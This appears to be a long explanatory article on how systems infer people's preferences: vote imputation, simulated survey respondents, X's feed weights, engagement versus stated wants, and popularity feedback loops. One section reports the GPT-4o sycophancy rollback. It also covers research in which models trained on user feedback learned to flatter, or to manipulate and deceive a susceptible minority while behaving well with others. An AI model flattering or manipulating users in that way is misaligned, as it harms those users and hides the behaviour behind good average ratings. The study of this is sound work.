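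*Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (2025) proposes reducing popularity bias by giving more weight in training to very active users with niche tastes, instead of pushing everyone toward obscure items. These users' data improved recommendations for mainstream users as well, so reducing the bias need not make recommendations worse overall.

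All these tests use people's past behaviour as the standard. That behaviour depends partly on what the site showed them, and this influence can increase a popular item's lead over time. Even if a system perfectly predicted which drug Ron would choose, it would still be the wrong drug for him.

### Filling in votes in public consultations

In a consultation, predicted votes can change what officials believe the public wants. Polis fills in each missing vote with the average vote on that proposal before it maps participants and sorts them into opinion groups. Remesh, a platform that the United Nations has used in peace-building, predicts missing votes by combining a language model's analysis of the proposals with patterns in the existing votes.

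Lequeu and colleagues tested how well methods for filling in missing votes preserve the overall pattern of opinion. They used ten existing datasets from Polis and Remesh and added four consultations from Make.org, with about 90,000 participants, more than a million votes and 22 languages. They hid 15 percent of the votes in each consultation and compared methods including matrix factorisation, matching people with similar voters, neural networks and a language model. Besides the usual accuracy score, they measured three kinds of distortion in the collective results.

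- The *approval rate hit ratio* is the share of proposals whose approval rate, after the model fills the gaps, falls within the 95 percent margin of error around the rate among actual votes.
- *Consensus distortion* finds the group whose approval of a proposal the model gets most wrong, and averages these worst errors over all proposals.
- *Community stability* measures whether people who voted alike before the gaps were filled still form the same groups afterwards.

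Checking a model's accuracy isn't enough. In an invented case, group A supports proposal 1 and opposes proposal 2, and group B does the reverse. A model predicts 50 percent support for both proposals in both groups. It is equally inaccurate for each group, so it passes a standard fairness test. If the groups are the same size, even the overall approval rates are correct. But the predictions make two groups that disagree completely look identical, so officials might conclude there is no conflict to resolve.

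Errors can also be concentrated on one proposal. In another illustration, a model predicts 75 percent of the hidden votes correctly but lowers a popular proposal's approval from 80 to 40 percent by guessing two of the five participants' votes on it wrong.

In the real data, accuracy only weakly predicted distortion. It explained 5 percent of the variation in the hit ratio, 14 percent in community stability and 13 percent in consensus distortion between political groups. The most accurate method, a neural network that treats votes as links between people and proposals, ranked fifth on the first two measures and sixth on the third. The method behind Remesh offered the best compromise, with slightly lower accuracy and much less distortion.

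No model reached a hit ratio of 0.95 on any consultation. That is the natural target because, if the people who voted on each proposal were a random sample of participants, about 95 percent of the true approval rates would fall within the margins. Giving the models more votes from each person improved accuracy and reduced consensus distortion but left the hit ratio largely unchanged, so a lack of data can't fully explain the shortfall.

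One possible cause is that the models turn every prediction into a yes or no. If 70 percent of participants support a proposal and the model can't distinguish them from the rest, it predicts yes for every missing vote, and approval rises toward 100 percent, just as film A took every place. Adding up probabilities instead of whole votes would avoid this.

However, the hit ratio can understate a model's accuracy. People who choose to vote on a proposal may be unusually keen on it, and a model that corrected for this would be marked wrong. Consensus distortion avoids this problem by comparing predictions with the hidden votes themselves, but the results were poor there too, and even the best average was 21.7 percentage points. Part of that may be noise, since the measure takes the largest error in any group and some groups have few hidden votes on a given proposal. Community stability was low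 throughout, with a best average of 22.9 out of 100.

Organisers don't always need to fill in missing votes. The average proposal in the European consultation received about 204 votes, enough to estimate its approval rate to within seven points if the voters were a random sample. Filling in votes matters more for comparing participants or finding groups among them, which is also where the distortions do the most harm.

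### Simulated survey respondents

Language models can extend preference inference to people who gave no answers. A researcher describes a person to the model, for instance a woman in her thirties with a degree, asks it to answer a survey as that person would, and repeats this for thousands of descriptions. Researchers call the result a *silicon sample*. Unlike the AI agents that infiltrate online panels, these respondents are openly artificial.

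The early results were encouraging. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) traces the idea to Argyle and colleagues, who reproduced overall patterns in American political surveys this way. Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology describes a study in *Nature*, led by Ashwini Ashokkumar, which found that language models predict the results of many social science experiments surprisingly well.

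AI simulations of survey respondents match public opinion better on familiar questions than on new ones. Morris, Leff and Enns, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, report that one system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump and within 1.8 points on voting for Congress. On newer or less prominent questions it was off by as much as 12.8 points, and newer models didn't help. The model may have learned the familiar answers from published polls, in which case it would be least useful where pollsters have no data. The tests come from Verasight, a company that surveys real people and so competes with simulated respondents.

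Simulated people also tend to be too typical of their group. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) reports that their answers exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look nearly universal. Pew Research Center also reports that AI estimates understate how much the public disagrees and represent Republican views less accurately than Democratic ones. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), Smith found that *digital twins*, simulations of particular people, were especially inaccurate for Republicans and Black adults.

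A model can exaggerate differences between groups and erase differences within them for the same reason. Suppose 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of an equally large group support a policy. A model that gives each simulated person their group's most likely answer will produce 100 percent support in the first group and none in the second. The overall figure is still correct at 50 percent, but the minority in each group has disappeared and the gap between the groups has grown from 20 points to 100. Real models are less extreme. Weighting the sample to match the population can't repair the error, as *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) points out, because the answers within each group are wrong.

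A simulated sample can match the public's level of support for every policy and still misrepresent which views people hold together. Suppose half the public supports two policies and the other half opposes both. If simulated respondents answer the two questions independently, each policy still gets 50 percent support, but half the sample supports one policy and opposes the other, which no real person does.

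Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, looked for such mismatches in two American surveys, using 100 questions from each. They measured the distance from each real respondent to the most similar simulated one and divided it by the distance between real respondents, so a score of 1 means the simulation is as good as a second human sample. To limit the effect of odd cases, they compared the distances within which 95 percent of respondents fell. The six language models scored between 1.20 and 1.28 on a survey of values and between 1.28 and 1.37 on an election survey. Some models produced mostly typical people and left out unusual ones, while others invented people unlike anyone in the survey.

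Simple statistical methods did better: drawing each answer separately from the real percentages scored 1.16 and 1.25, and a method that also kept the correlations between pairs of questions scored 1.04 and 1.09. Kumagae and Kaneko fitted these methods to the same people they were trying to match, which gave the methods an advantage. Larger models and more reasoning narrowed the gap, but no setting beat the method that kept the correlations.

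Language models may be more useful for estimating how a group's answers would divide than for simulating its members. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites work by Meister and colleagues in which models were better at the first task. A model asked for percentages can include the minority's share, but a simulated person has to pick one answer. Such estimates could help researchers test a questionnaire before using it, but they would still need to ask real people to learn whether opinion had changed.

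## What optimising for engagement and approval selects

Social media platforms also predict behaviour to decide what each person sees next. For every available post, a platform estimates how likely a user is to like it, reply to it or hide it, and puts the posts with the best estimates at the top. This is ranking by *engagement*, the behaviour that a platform records. More accurate predictions make the feed better at producing engagement, but whether they also make it better for the user depends on which behaviours the platform counts and how much weight it gives each.

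### How X scores a post

X, formerly Twitter, publishes much of the code behind its For You feed. A release on 13 August 2026 added the weights the company uses, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the same code, describes how the ranking works.

1. X gathers a few thousand posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers.
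2. A model called Phoenix makes about sixty predictions for each post. They include the probability that this user will like it, reply to it, copy its link or report it, and the number of seconds the user will spend on it.
3. X multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results.
4. X then adjusts the totals. Posts from strangers lose a quarter of their score, for example, and a second post by the same author loses three eighths.

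Suppose X has to rank a landscape photograph and a political provocation, both posted by accounts a user follows. The probabilities below are invented, but the weights are from August 2026.

| Predicted action | Weight | Landscape | Provocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 2% |
| Reply | 5 | 0.5% | 3% |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| Total score | | 0.053 | 0.074 |

The user is five times as likely to like the landscape as the provocation, and four times as likely to reject the provocation as the landscape. The system still ranks the provocation first because the user is more likely to reply to it, and a furious reply counts as much as a friendly one.

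The weights in X's code multiply the probability that a particular viewer will do something, not the number of people who have done it. X explained this in a note added to the code after many people wrongly concluded from a report's weight of −234 that one report cancels 468 likes. Antipov writes that a report is on average over a thousand times less likely than a like, so reports typically move a score less than half as much as likes do.

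The weights change often. Mick tracks each release in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* with the help of an AI model. Between August and a release in late November or early December 2026, the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 to −55.72 in four steps, and the weight on a like is now 0.708. If the weight on replies is still 5, these changes reverse the order in the example, with the landscape at 0.068 and the provocation at 0.053, even though the user's interests are the same.

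X has also started labelling posts that fish for replies. According to X's description of the label, predicted replies to such a post don't count toward its score, which would make the provocation's score negative. Mick could not confirm that this rule is active, because the public code doesn't include the final switch that controls it.

Replies used to count for even more. When Twitter first published ranking code in 2023, a reply was worth 27 retweets or 54 likes, according to CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*. By August 2026 it was worth ten likes, or forty if the viewer and the author follow each other and the post is an original one. The bonus for mutual follows partly separates conversations with friends from arguments with strangers. Otherwise X applies the same reply weight to people who mostly answer posts they enjoy and people who mostly answer posts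 they can't stand, so it systematically misjudges what the second group wants to see.

Viewing time is a more passive signal. In August each predicted second had a weight of 0.004, so about two minutes of predicted viewing counted as much as a like predicted with certainty. *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that Musk said in October that X was developing models to better predict viewing time and whether people finish reading. This might reduce the advantage of posts that provoke replies, but people also spend time on things they later wish they had skipped.

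### Two selves with one viewing history

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan modelled such regret in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). In their model, a platform sincerely wants to make its users happy but can observe only what they do. Each user has an impulsive self, which wants the next item whenever it is tempting enough, and a reflective self, which weighs the item against other uses of the time. The platform cannot tell which self produced a user's viewing history.

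In a simplified version, every video lasts a minute, and each minute of watching takes 1 point from the reflective self, because the user could have done something else. A worthwhile video gives the reflective self 3 points and any other video gives it nothing. The feed shows the worthwhile videos first. Once they run out, the reflective self wants to stop, but before each further video the impulsive self takes over with probability p and keeps watching. On average, the user watches p / (1 − p) extra videos.

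| Feed | Worthwhile videos | Chance that the impulsive self takes over | Average minutes watched | Net value to the reflective self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 50% | 6 | 9 |
| More tempting | 5 | 90% | 14 | 1 |
| Even more tempting | 5 | 95% | 24 | −9 |
| Better videos | 10 | 50% | 11 | 19 |

A platform that tested the "more tempting" feed against the original would see viewing time more than double and would probably adopt it, though the user's own valuation falls from 9 to 1. It would also prefer this feed to the one with better videos, because the user watches for 14 minutes instead of 11. Adding worthwhile videos raises both viewing time and value, so an increase in viewing time alone doesn't show whether the videos got better or the feed just got more tempting.

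The third feed is worse for the reflective self than no feed. If that self controls whether to open the app, viewing time will drop from 24 minutes to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why people sometimes quit a platform abruptly after using it more and more. It also suggests that whether people choose to come back is a better signal than minutes viewed. Some researchers have built recommenders on this idea, though people can also come back out of habit.

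The model assumes that the reflective self is the right judge of the user's interest. Harsanyi would mostly have agreed, but a person who feels guilty about an evening of silly videos may have needed the rest. The 2023 paper *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* found a similar tension in an experiment comparing recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed them more, but they didn't feel better off, thought their time less well spent, and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. Because people did enjoy these recommendations more, their choices weren't simply mistakes, but they were poor evidence of what people thought worth their time.

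### What Twitter's algorithm added in 2023

To find out whether a real platform favours the impulsive self, researchers need to separate the effect of the ranking from users' own choices. A feed may contain angry posts because the user follows angry people. To separate the two, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared two feeds for the same person in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*.

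The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement algorithm would have shown each user, and the researchers also retrieved the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order. For each one, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

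The table gives the difference between the engagement and chronological feeds in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings typically vary between tweets.

| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Wish to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would make the average tweet in the engagement feed angrier than about 68 percent of tweets in the chronological one. Partisanship and hostility toward the other political side were each 0.24 higher in the engagement feed. Readers felt 0.17 worse about their political opponents and 0.08 better about their own side. GPT-4 rated what the same tweets expressed, using only their text, and its results were broadly similar.

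Overall, participants slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets, which made them happier but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Its clear failure was with politics, where it chose tweets that people wanted less than those they would have seen in chronological order. Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement feed made people spend more time on the site, so people's behaviour did not match their stated preferences.

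Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the reader wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't want more, and kept the top ten. These tweets expressed more happiness, less anger and less partisanship than those in the engagement feed. But this change came almost entirely from dropping tweets from the other political side, along with attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement feed.

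People who say what they want may therefore ask for views they agree with, including hostile ones, but this doesn't settle what is good for them. Someone who never meets an opposing argument can't correct a false belief, and Harsanyi wanted to remove false beliefs from people's preferences. An earlier study of Facebook found the opposite for race and religion, where ranking by stated preferences showed people less content from their own group. Perhaps people favour their own side more deliberately in politics.

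The third feed also drew on only about twenty tweets per person, roughly half of them selected by the engagement algorithm, so it could offer few civil tweets from opponents if the pool contained few. Many tweets had tied scores, so the feed could be improved without overriding anyone's stated preferences. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets instead of at random, hostility fell sharply and exposure to the reader's own side did not increase.

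The audit's findings may not apply to Twitter users in general, because its participants were younger and more Democratic. Of the participants, 53 percent were aged 18 to 34, compared with 33 percent of Twitter users in a national survey, and 56 percent were Democrats, compared with 43 percent. The algorithm also influences the chronological feed, because people often follow accounts that it has shown them, so the measured differences between the feeds could be too small.

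### Values people hold and posts they answer

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, used people's general values rather than their momentary judgements of single tweets. They recruited 715 American X users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. They collected each person's For You feed and the posts available from accounts the person followed.

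The researchers measured values using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and security. Participants reported how much each value mattered to them. A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values each post expressed. From these labels, the researchers estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in the For You feed.

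They compared the results using rank correlation. The correlation is 1 if the order of a person's values by importance matches their order by how much the feed promotes them, −1 if one order is the exact reverse of the other, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Comparison with people's own values | Everyone | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts from accounts they follow | 0.30 | about the same | about the same |
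| Values the algorithm promoted | −0.15 | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values promoted, in the replication | not stated | −0.20 | 0.04 |

People had chosen accounts that reflected their values fairly well, but among those accounts' posts, the algorithm slightly favoured the ones that matched their values less well. It promoted posts about following rules, security and tradition, and demoted posts about caring, dependability and nature. The finding for Democrats held up in the replication. The figure for Republicans went from slightly negative to slightly positive, so it is safer to call the algorithm roughly neutral for them.

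This partisan gap fits an experiment reported in Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026), in which switching on the For You feed appeared to make users' opinions more conservative.

Epstein and colleagues looked for an explanation in what people did with posts over the next 24 hours. Likes correlated with people's values at 0.25 among Democrats and 0.22 among Republicans, and reposts at 0.41 and 0.28. For replies the correlation was close to zero, at −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans. People apparently repost what they agree with but often reply to what they don't, and X gave replies a high weight. If Democrats reply to posts they dislike, the algorithm may learn to show them more such posts.

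The evidence for this mechanism is thin. Only about 65 of the 961 recorded actions (6.8 percent) were replies. The study measured the values in the posts people answered, not whether the replies were angry, and it didn't test what would happen if X stopped counting replies. X has since changed its weights, so the figures may not describe the current feed.

Another possible mechanism is that the algorithm learns partly from what is popular across the whole platform. The posts with the most likes, reposts and replies overall matched Republicans' values better than Democrats'. If the algorithm does learn from overall popularity, the more active side's tastes may shape the other side's feeds. That would amplify a majority, counted in actions instead of people, as in matrix factorisation.

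A feed can also serve someone well without matching their values. A person who ranks caring first may still want to read about a rise in burglaries, which a model might label as a post about security. The correlations show that the algorithm's choices did not reflect people's stated priorities, but they can't measure how much anyone lost as a result.

### How much comes from the users

Other research gives users a larger role. Several studies found that viewers mostly reached extreme YouTube videos through subscriptions and links from other sites. These viewers had already chosen the channel or gone looking for the videos, whereas critics had long suspected that recommendations led people to them step by step.

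In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024), Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues tried to separate the effect of YouTube's recommendations from users' own choices. They had automated accounts watch the same videos as real users, to train YouTube's recommender on those users' tastes. Some accounts then kept copying the users, while others followed the recommendations. The accounts that followed the recommendations watched videos that were less partisan on average, especially when they had copied heavy viewers of partisan content. The apparent amplification in these viewers' histories therefore came mostly from their own choices.

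Manoel Horta Ribeiro, Veniamin Veselovsky and Robert West simulated users of a recommender system in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (2023). A user who accepted every recommendation would drift toward niche, extreme items. But when users chose according to how much they valued each item, most ignored the extreme ones, and the recommender learned to show those items less often. Audits based on accepting every recommendation can therefore find amplification that real people would rarely experience.

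These findings are compatible with those from Twitter, because the studies measured different outcomes on platforms with different algorithms. Milli and colleagues held constant the accounts people followed and still found that ranking showed them angrier tweets, whereas the YouTube studies measured how partisan people's viewing became. The evidence that ranking changes what people see is stronger than the evidence that it changes what they believe. Large experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election found that the ranking algorithm had no significant effect on hostility between parties over periods of up to three months.

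Treating a viewing history as a user's true leanings is also a problem. In the example with the two selves, an account that copied the user would reproduce all the videos the reflective self regretted. Showing that people chose what they watched removes some of the blame from the algorithm, but it doesn't establish that the choices served them.

### Approval ratings and the GPT-4o rollback

Chatbot developers can ask users for their opinion directly, with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on each answer. Unlike viewing time, a rating requires the user to make a judgement, but users usually make it before they have acted on the answer. Ron, who wanted the wrong drug for his pneumonia, might well have given a thumbs-up to a chatbot that agreed with him.

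On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, and explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

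The update had added a new reward to the model's training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. For example, suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.6 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. Training favours the flattering answer once user ratings make up more than 40 percent of the total, even though most users like both answers.

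OpenAI's pre-release checks did not stop it. The standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went with the favourable numbers. Asking more users would not have helped much, because the trial measured the same kind of approval that had skewed the training, so it was not an independent check.

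OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company changed several things at once and did not publish a test that isolated the effect of the ratings. Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues had run more controlled tests in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), training language models to maximise positive feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users who rewarded such behaviour. When only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else.

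In the Pell Grants example, one answer had to suit everybody. A model that adapts to each user can satisfy the majority while exploiting a small minority, and its average rating would still look excellent. Williams and colleagues tried additional safety training and AI judges that filtered out bad answers. These helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. The users were simulated, so the tests show what such training can produce, but not how often this happens in practice.

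Later experiments with people support the idea that optimising for approval rewards flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than other people did. They then had 1,604 participants consider personal conflicts, and some discussed one of their own with a chatbot. Those who got sycophantic answers became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

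Some of these participants may have been in the right, and nobody could check the other side of a real quarrel. But flattery made people more certain without giving them any new information about the conflict. Tracking return visits can reveal a feed that people regret, but it would not have revealed this problem, because the flattered participants wanted to come back.

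## How feedback loops enlarge early leads and change opinions

In a *feedback loop*, a system's output changes the behaviour or opinions it next measures. People may copy choices they can see are popular. Even if nobody copies anyone else, a recommender may learn from choices that its own recommendations shaped. What people see may also change what they want, or what they think other people want. Copying and distorted training data don't change people's underlying tastes, so better measurement could in principle recover them, but if the tastes themselves change, it will only record the new ones.

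### How chance leads become permanent

A model named after the mathematician George Pólya shows the effect of copying alone. An urn holds one white ball and one black ball. Somebody draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats the process. If the balls stand for downloads of two equally good songs, each new listener picks a song with probability equal to its share of the downloads so far.

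The chance of drawing white twice in a row is 1/2 × 2/3, or one in three. The chance of drawing black twice is the same, which leaves one in three for one of each. Every possible split remains equally likely after any number of draws. In the long run, white's share is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100 percent. Half the time it ends below 25 percent or above 75 percent, which means one song gets more than three quarters of the downloads even though the two songs are equally good.

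Most of this luck comes early. The song that gets the first new download finishes ahead three times out of four, while the millionth download hardly matters. Having more listeners makes the shares steadier without making them more accurate. Over many runs each song would average half the downloads, but a real song comes out only once, so its luck never averages out. A site can limit the luck by hiding the counts at first. If 200 people choose before anyone sees a count, each song's final share will usually be between about 40 and 60 percent.

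Copying can also turn a slight preference into near-total dominance. If each download of one song attracts 10 percent more new downloads than each download of the other, the better song's share eventually approaches 100 percent. This can take so long that the other song is still ahead in about one run in five when the better song reaches a million downloads.

In the basic urn, a song with twice as many downloads as another is twice as likely to get the next one. Oliveira (2018), in *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback*, studied stronger copying, in which a song's chance is proportional to its downloads raised to a power p. When p is 2, a song with twice as many downloads is four times as likely to get the next one. For any p above 1, one song eventually gets every new download, even if the songs are equally good. A clear leader may take a long time to emerge, but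 its lead then tends to last. A song with 52 percent of a very large number of downloads will almost certainly never fall to 51 percent. When p is below 1, the shares even out.

### Eight versions of the same music chart

Nobody can release a real song twice to see whether it would be a hit both times, so Salganik, Dodds and Watts ran the same small music market several times at once in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They recruited 14,341 people, mostly young Americans, to a website called Music Lab, where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked.

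A fifth of the visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers divided the rest at random among eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, and showed them how many times earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. They ran two experiments this way, listing the songs in random order in the first and by popularity in the second.

The table shows results for visitors who could see the counts, from *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009). The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 if every song gets the same number of downloads to nearly 1 if one song gets them all.

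| | Random order | Sorted by popularity |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of listening to the most popular song | about 20% | almost 50% |
| Chance of listening to a song of middling popularity | about 7% | about 5% |
| Gini coefficient in the eight worlds | 0.28–0.42 | 0.45–0.56 |

The Gini coefficient was only 0.19 among visitors to the second experiment who chose without seeing counts. The extra inequality among those who saw counts is a form of majority amplification, because the winning songs got a larger share than they would have if people had chosen independently. Inequality levelled off as more people took part, so no song was on course to take the entire share. Convenience may also explain part of the difference between the two experiments, since the song at the top of a list is the easiest to click.

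The same song could do well in one world and badly in another. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share of downloads among people who couldn't see the download counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The best songs varied most in market share from world to world.

Averaging each song's rank over all eight worlds gave a clearer measure of its quality. These averages had a correlation of 0.93 between the first and second experiments. The downloads therefore contained information about what these visitors liked, but no single chart was a reliable guide to their tastes. Salganik and Watts point out that the counts help each visitor find good songs, but visitors who rely on them make the chart less informative. Like voters who copy an opinion leader, these visitors add to the total without adding a separate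 judgement.

A third experiment with 2,930 older and more international participants found similar copying. When they could see the counts, these participants listened to about seven songs each, twice as many as the younger group, and success seemed more predictable. Salganik and Watts suspect this was because good songs were less likely to go unheard. The two groups also had different tastes. An acoustic ballad called "Life's Mystery" finished in the bottom half in six of the younger group's eight worlds, but came fifth and sixth in the older group's two.

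### False upvotes and published polls

Copying also affects how people rate things they have just read. In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) ran a randomised experiment on a news site where users vote comments up or down. According to MIT News, it covered 101,281 comments over five months. The researchers gave some comments a fake positive rating and others a fake negative one. The next person to see a comment with a fake positive rating was 32 percent more likely to vote it up, and these comments ended with ratings 25 percent higher on average.

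False negative ratings had no such lasting effect. They attracted more downvotes, but also more upvotes from people who apparently wanted to correct them, and the two cancelled out. The Pólya urn has no correction like this. The sociologist Duncan Watts, who co-created Music Lab, suggested that users of this site might have been inclined to vote positively. Users copied positive ratings in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT or general news.

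Because the researchers chose the comments at random, differences in quality can't explain the 25 percent increase. The increase could have come from attracting more generous voters, but *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (Taylor, 2013) reports little evidence of this. At least some people seem to have judged the same comment more favourably because others had apparently liked it. The experiment doesn't show how much of the usual difference between high and low ratings comes from copying and how much from quality.

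Opinion polls also show voters which party is ahead, and voters may then move toward it (a *bandwagon effect*) or toward a party that is behind (an *underdog effect*). In *The bandwagon effect in an online experiment with real political organisations* (Farjam, 2021), participants voted on how to divide $1,200 among political groups. Showing them polls increased votes for the most popular option by 7 percent on average and drew votes from both small and middling options. *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls?* also found a bandwagon effect, which was strongest for parties that were gaining support. *How Election Polls Shape Voting Behavior*, by Dahlgaard and colleagues, found no evidence that the effect of polls varied across social groups.

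The size of the effect in real elections is less clear. In *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues found moves toward leading parties, which they linked to a lack of political expertise, and moves toward trailing parties, which they linked to a concern for fairness. Rothschild and Malhotra, in *Are public opinion polls self-fulfilling prophecies?*, wrote that much of the evidence was old and that few studies used national samples. Roy, Singh and Fournier (2021), in *The Power of Polls?*, still called the effect of polls on voting uncertain.

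A bandwagon effect does not always keep growing. Suppose each extra point in a poll adds a tenth of a point to a party's real support. A poll that overstates the party by 5 points will then add half a point. If later polls are accurate, the next one will include that half point and add a tenth of it, and so on, for a total gain of about 0.56 points. The gain would grow without limit only if each point in a poll added at least one point of real support. But even a half-point gain caused entirely by a polling error can decide a close election.

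### Recommenders that learn from their own influence

A recommender can create a feedback loop even if users never see what others chose. Suppose 50 percent of viewers enjoy film A and 60 percent enjoy film B. A platform shows each film to ten people and then recommends whichever got more likes. About one time in four, A will get more likes by chance. If the platform then shows only A, it will collect thousands of likes for A and no evidence that B is better.

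Data from a real platform can't show how much users lose this way, because nobody knows their true preferences. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) instead simulated users and set in advance how much utility each user would get from every item. Each simulation had 100 users and added ten new items at every step. Users had a good but imperfect idea of what they would enjoy, and chose one item at a time.

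An item's position in the list also affected the simulated users' choices. A user would choose the tenth item over the first only if it looked more than six times as good. The users didn't copy one another and their tastes never changed, so the simulations isolated the effect of the recommendations.

Chaney and colleagues tested recommenders based on popularity, item descriptions, social connections and matrix factorisation. They compared these with random recommendations and an ideal recommender that knew how much each user would actually value each item. In some simulations, each recommender trained once, on choices users made before it began operating. In others, it retrained at every step on all the choices so far, including those it had influenced.

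The researchers then measured how much similar users' choices overlapped. If two users each choose ten items and four are the same, they choose 16 different items between them, so the overlap is 4/16, or 25 percent. Some overlap is good because people with similar tastes should often choose the same things, so they used the ideal recommender as the benchmark.

After a single round of training, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then returned to it. With repeated training, the overlap rose above the ideal level under every recommender except the random one, and kept growing without a matching gain in utility. Users with little in common also became more alike. Recommending by popularity affected these users most, and recommending by item description affected them least.

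Users who lost the most utility compared with the ideal also tended to overlap the most with their nearest neighbours. This is only a correlation, but we would expect it if the system steered people with unusual tastes toward other people's favourites, as matrix factorisation can do even without feedback. The simulations show that retraining can cause such losses, but we can't infer from a hundred simulated users how large the losses are on a real platform. Chaney and colleagues think their model may understate the harm, because it leaves out people's liking for variety.

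Platforms can reduce the problem by accounting for how often they showed each item. Suppose 900 people see film A and 450 like it, while 100 people see film B and 60 like it. A has more than seven times as many likes, but dividing by the number of viewers shows that B was liked more often, by 60 percent of viewers compared with 50 percent for A. On a personalised feed, where users have different chances of seeing an item, the platform can weight each choice by 1 divided by that user's chance of seeing the item. In a preliminary test by Chaney and colleagues, this weighting increased utility and made users' choices less alike.

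Weighting adds noise because it relies heavily on the few people who saw rarely shown items. With only 100 viewers, B's approval rate has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. If nobody saw B, weighting can't be used at all. *Random exploration* solves this by occasionally showing people items that the system would not otherwise choose. If a platform shows B to a random 5 percent of 10,000 users, it can estimate B's approval rate to within about four points. However, those 500 people get a film that looked like the worse choice at the time.

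The same loop can mislead researchers who test new algorithms on old data. Chaney and colleagues warn that such tests favour algorithms similar to the one that was running when people made their choices. Their examples are MovieLens, which recommends films by comparing users' ratings, and Douban, which has features based on popularity. Much of the research on popularity bias uses data from these sites, so the problem may affect its results.

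### How X's feed changed political opinions

Real users' opinions, unlike those of simulated users, can change. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*) paid American users of X to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic For You feed or the chronological feed, assigned at random. Of the 4,965 people who completed the experiment, 76 percent had already been using For You and 24 percent the chronological feed, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

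The table compares people who switched with people who stayed on the same feed. The differences are in percentage points.

| Outcome | Switched algorithm on | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritised issues important to Republicans, such as crime and immigration | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Did not view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
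| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the changes after switching on were statistically significant, but none after switching off were. Neither switch detectably affected party loyalty or hostility between the parties.

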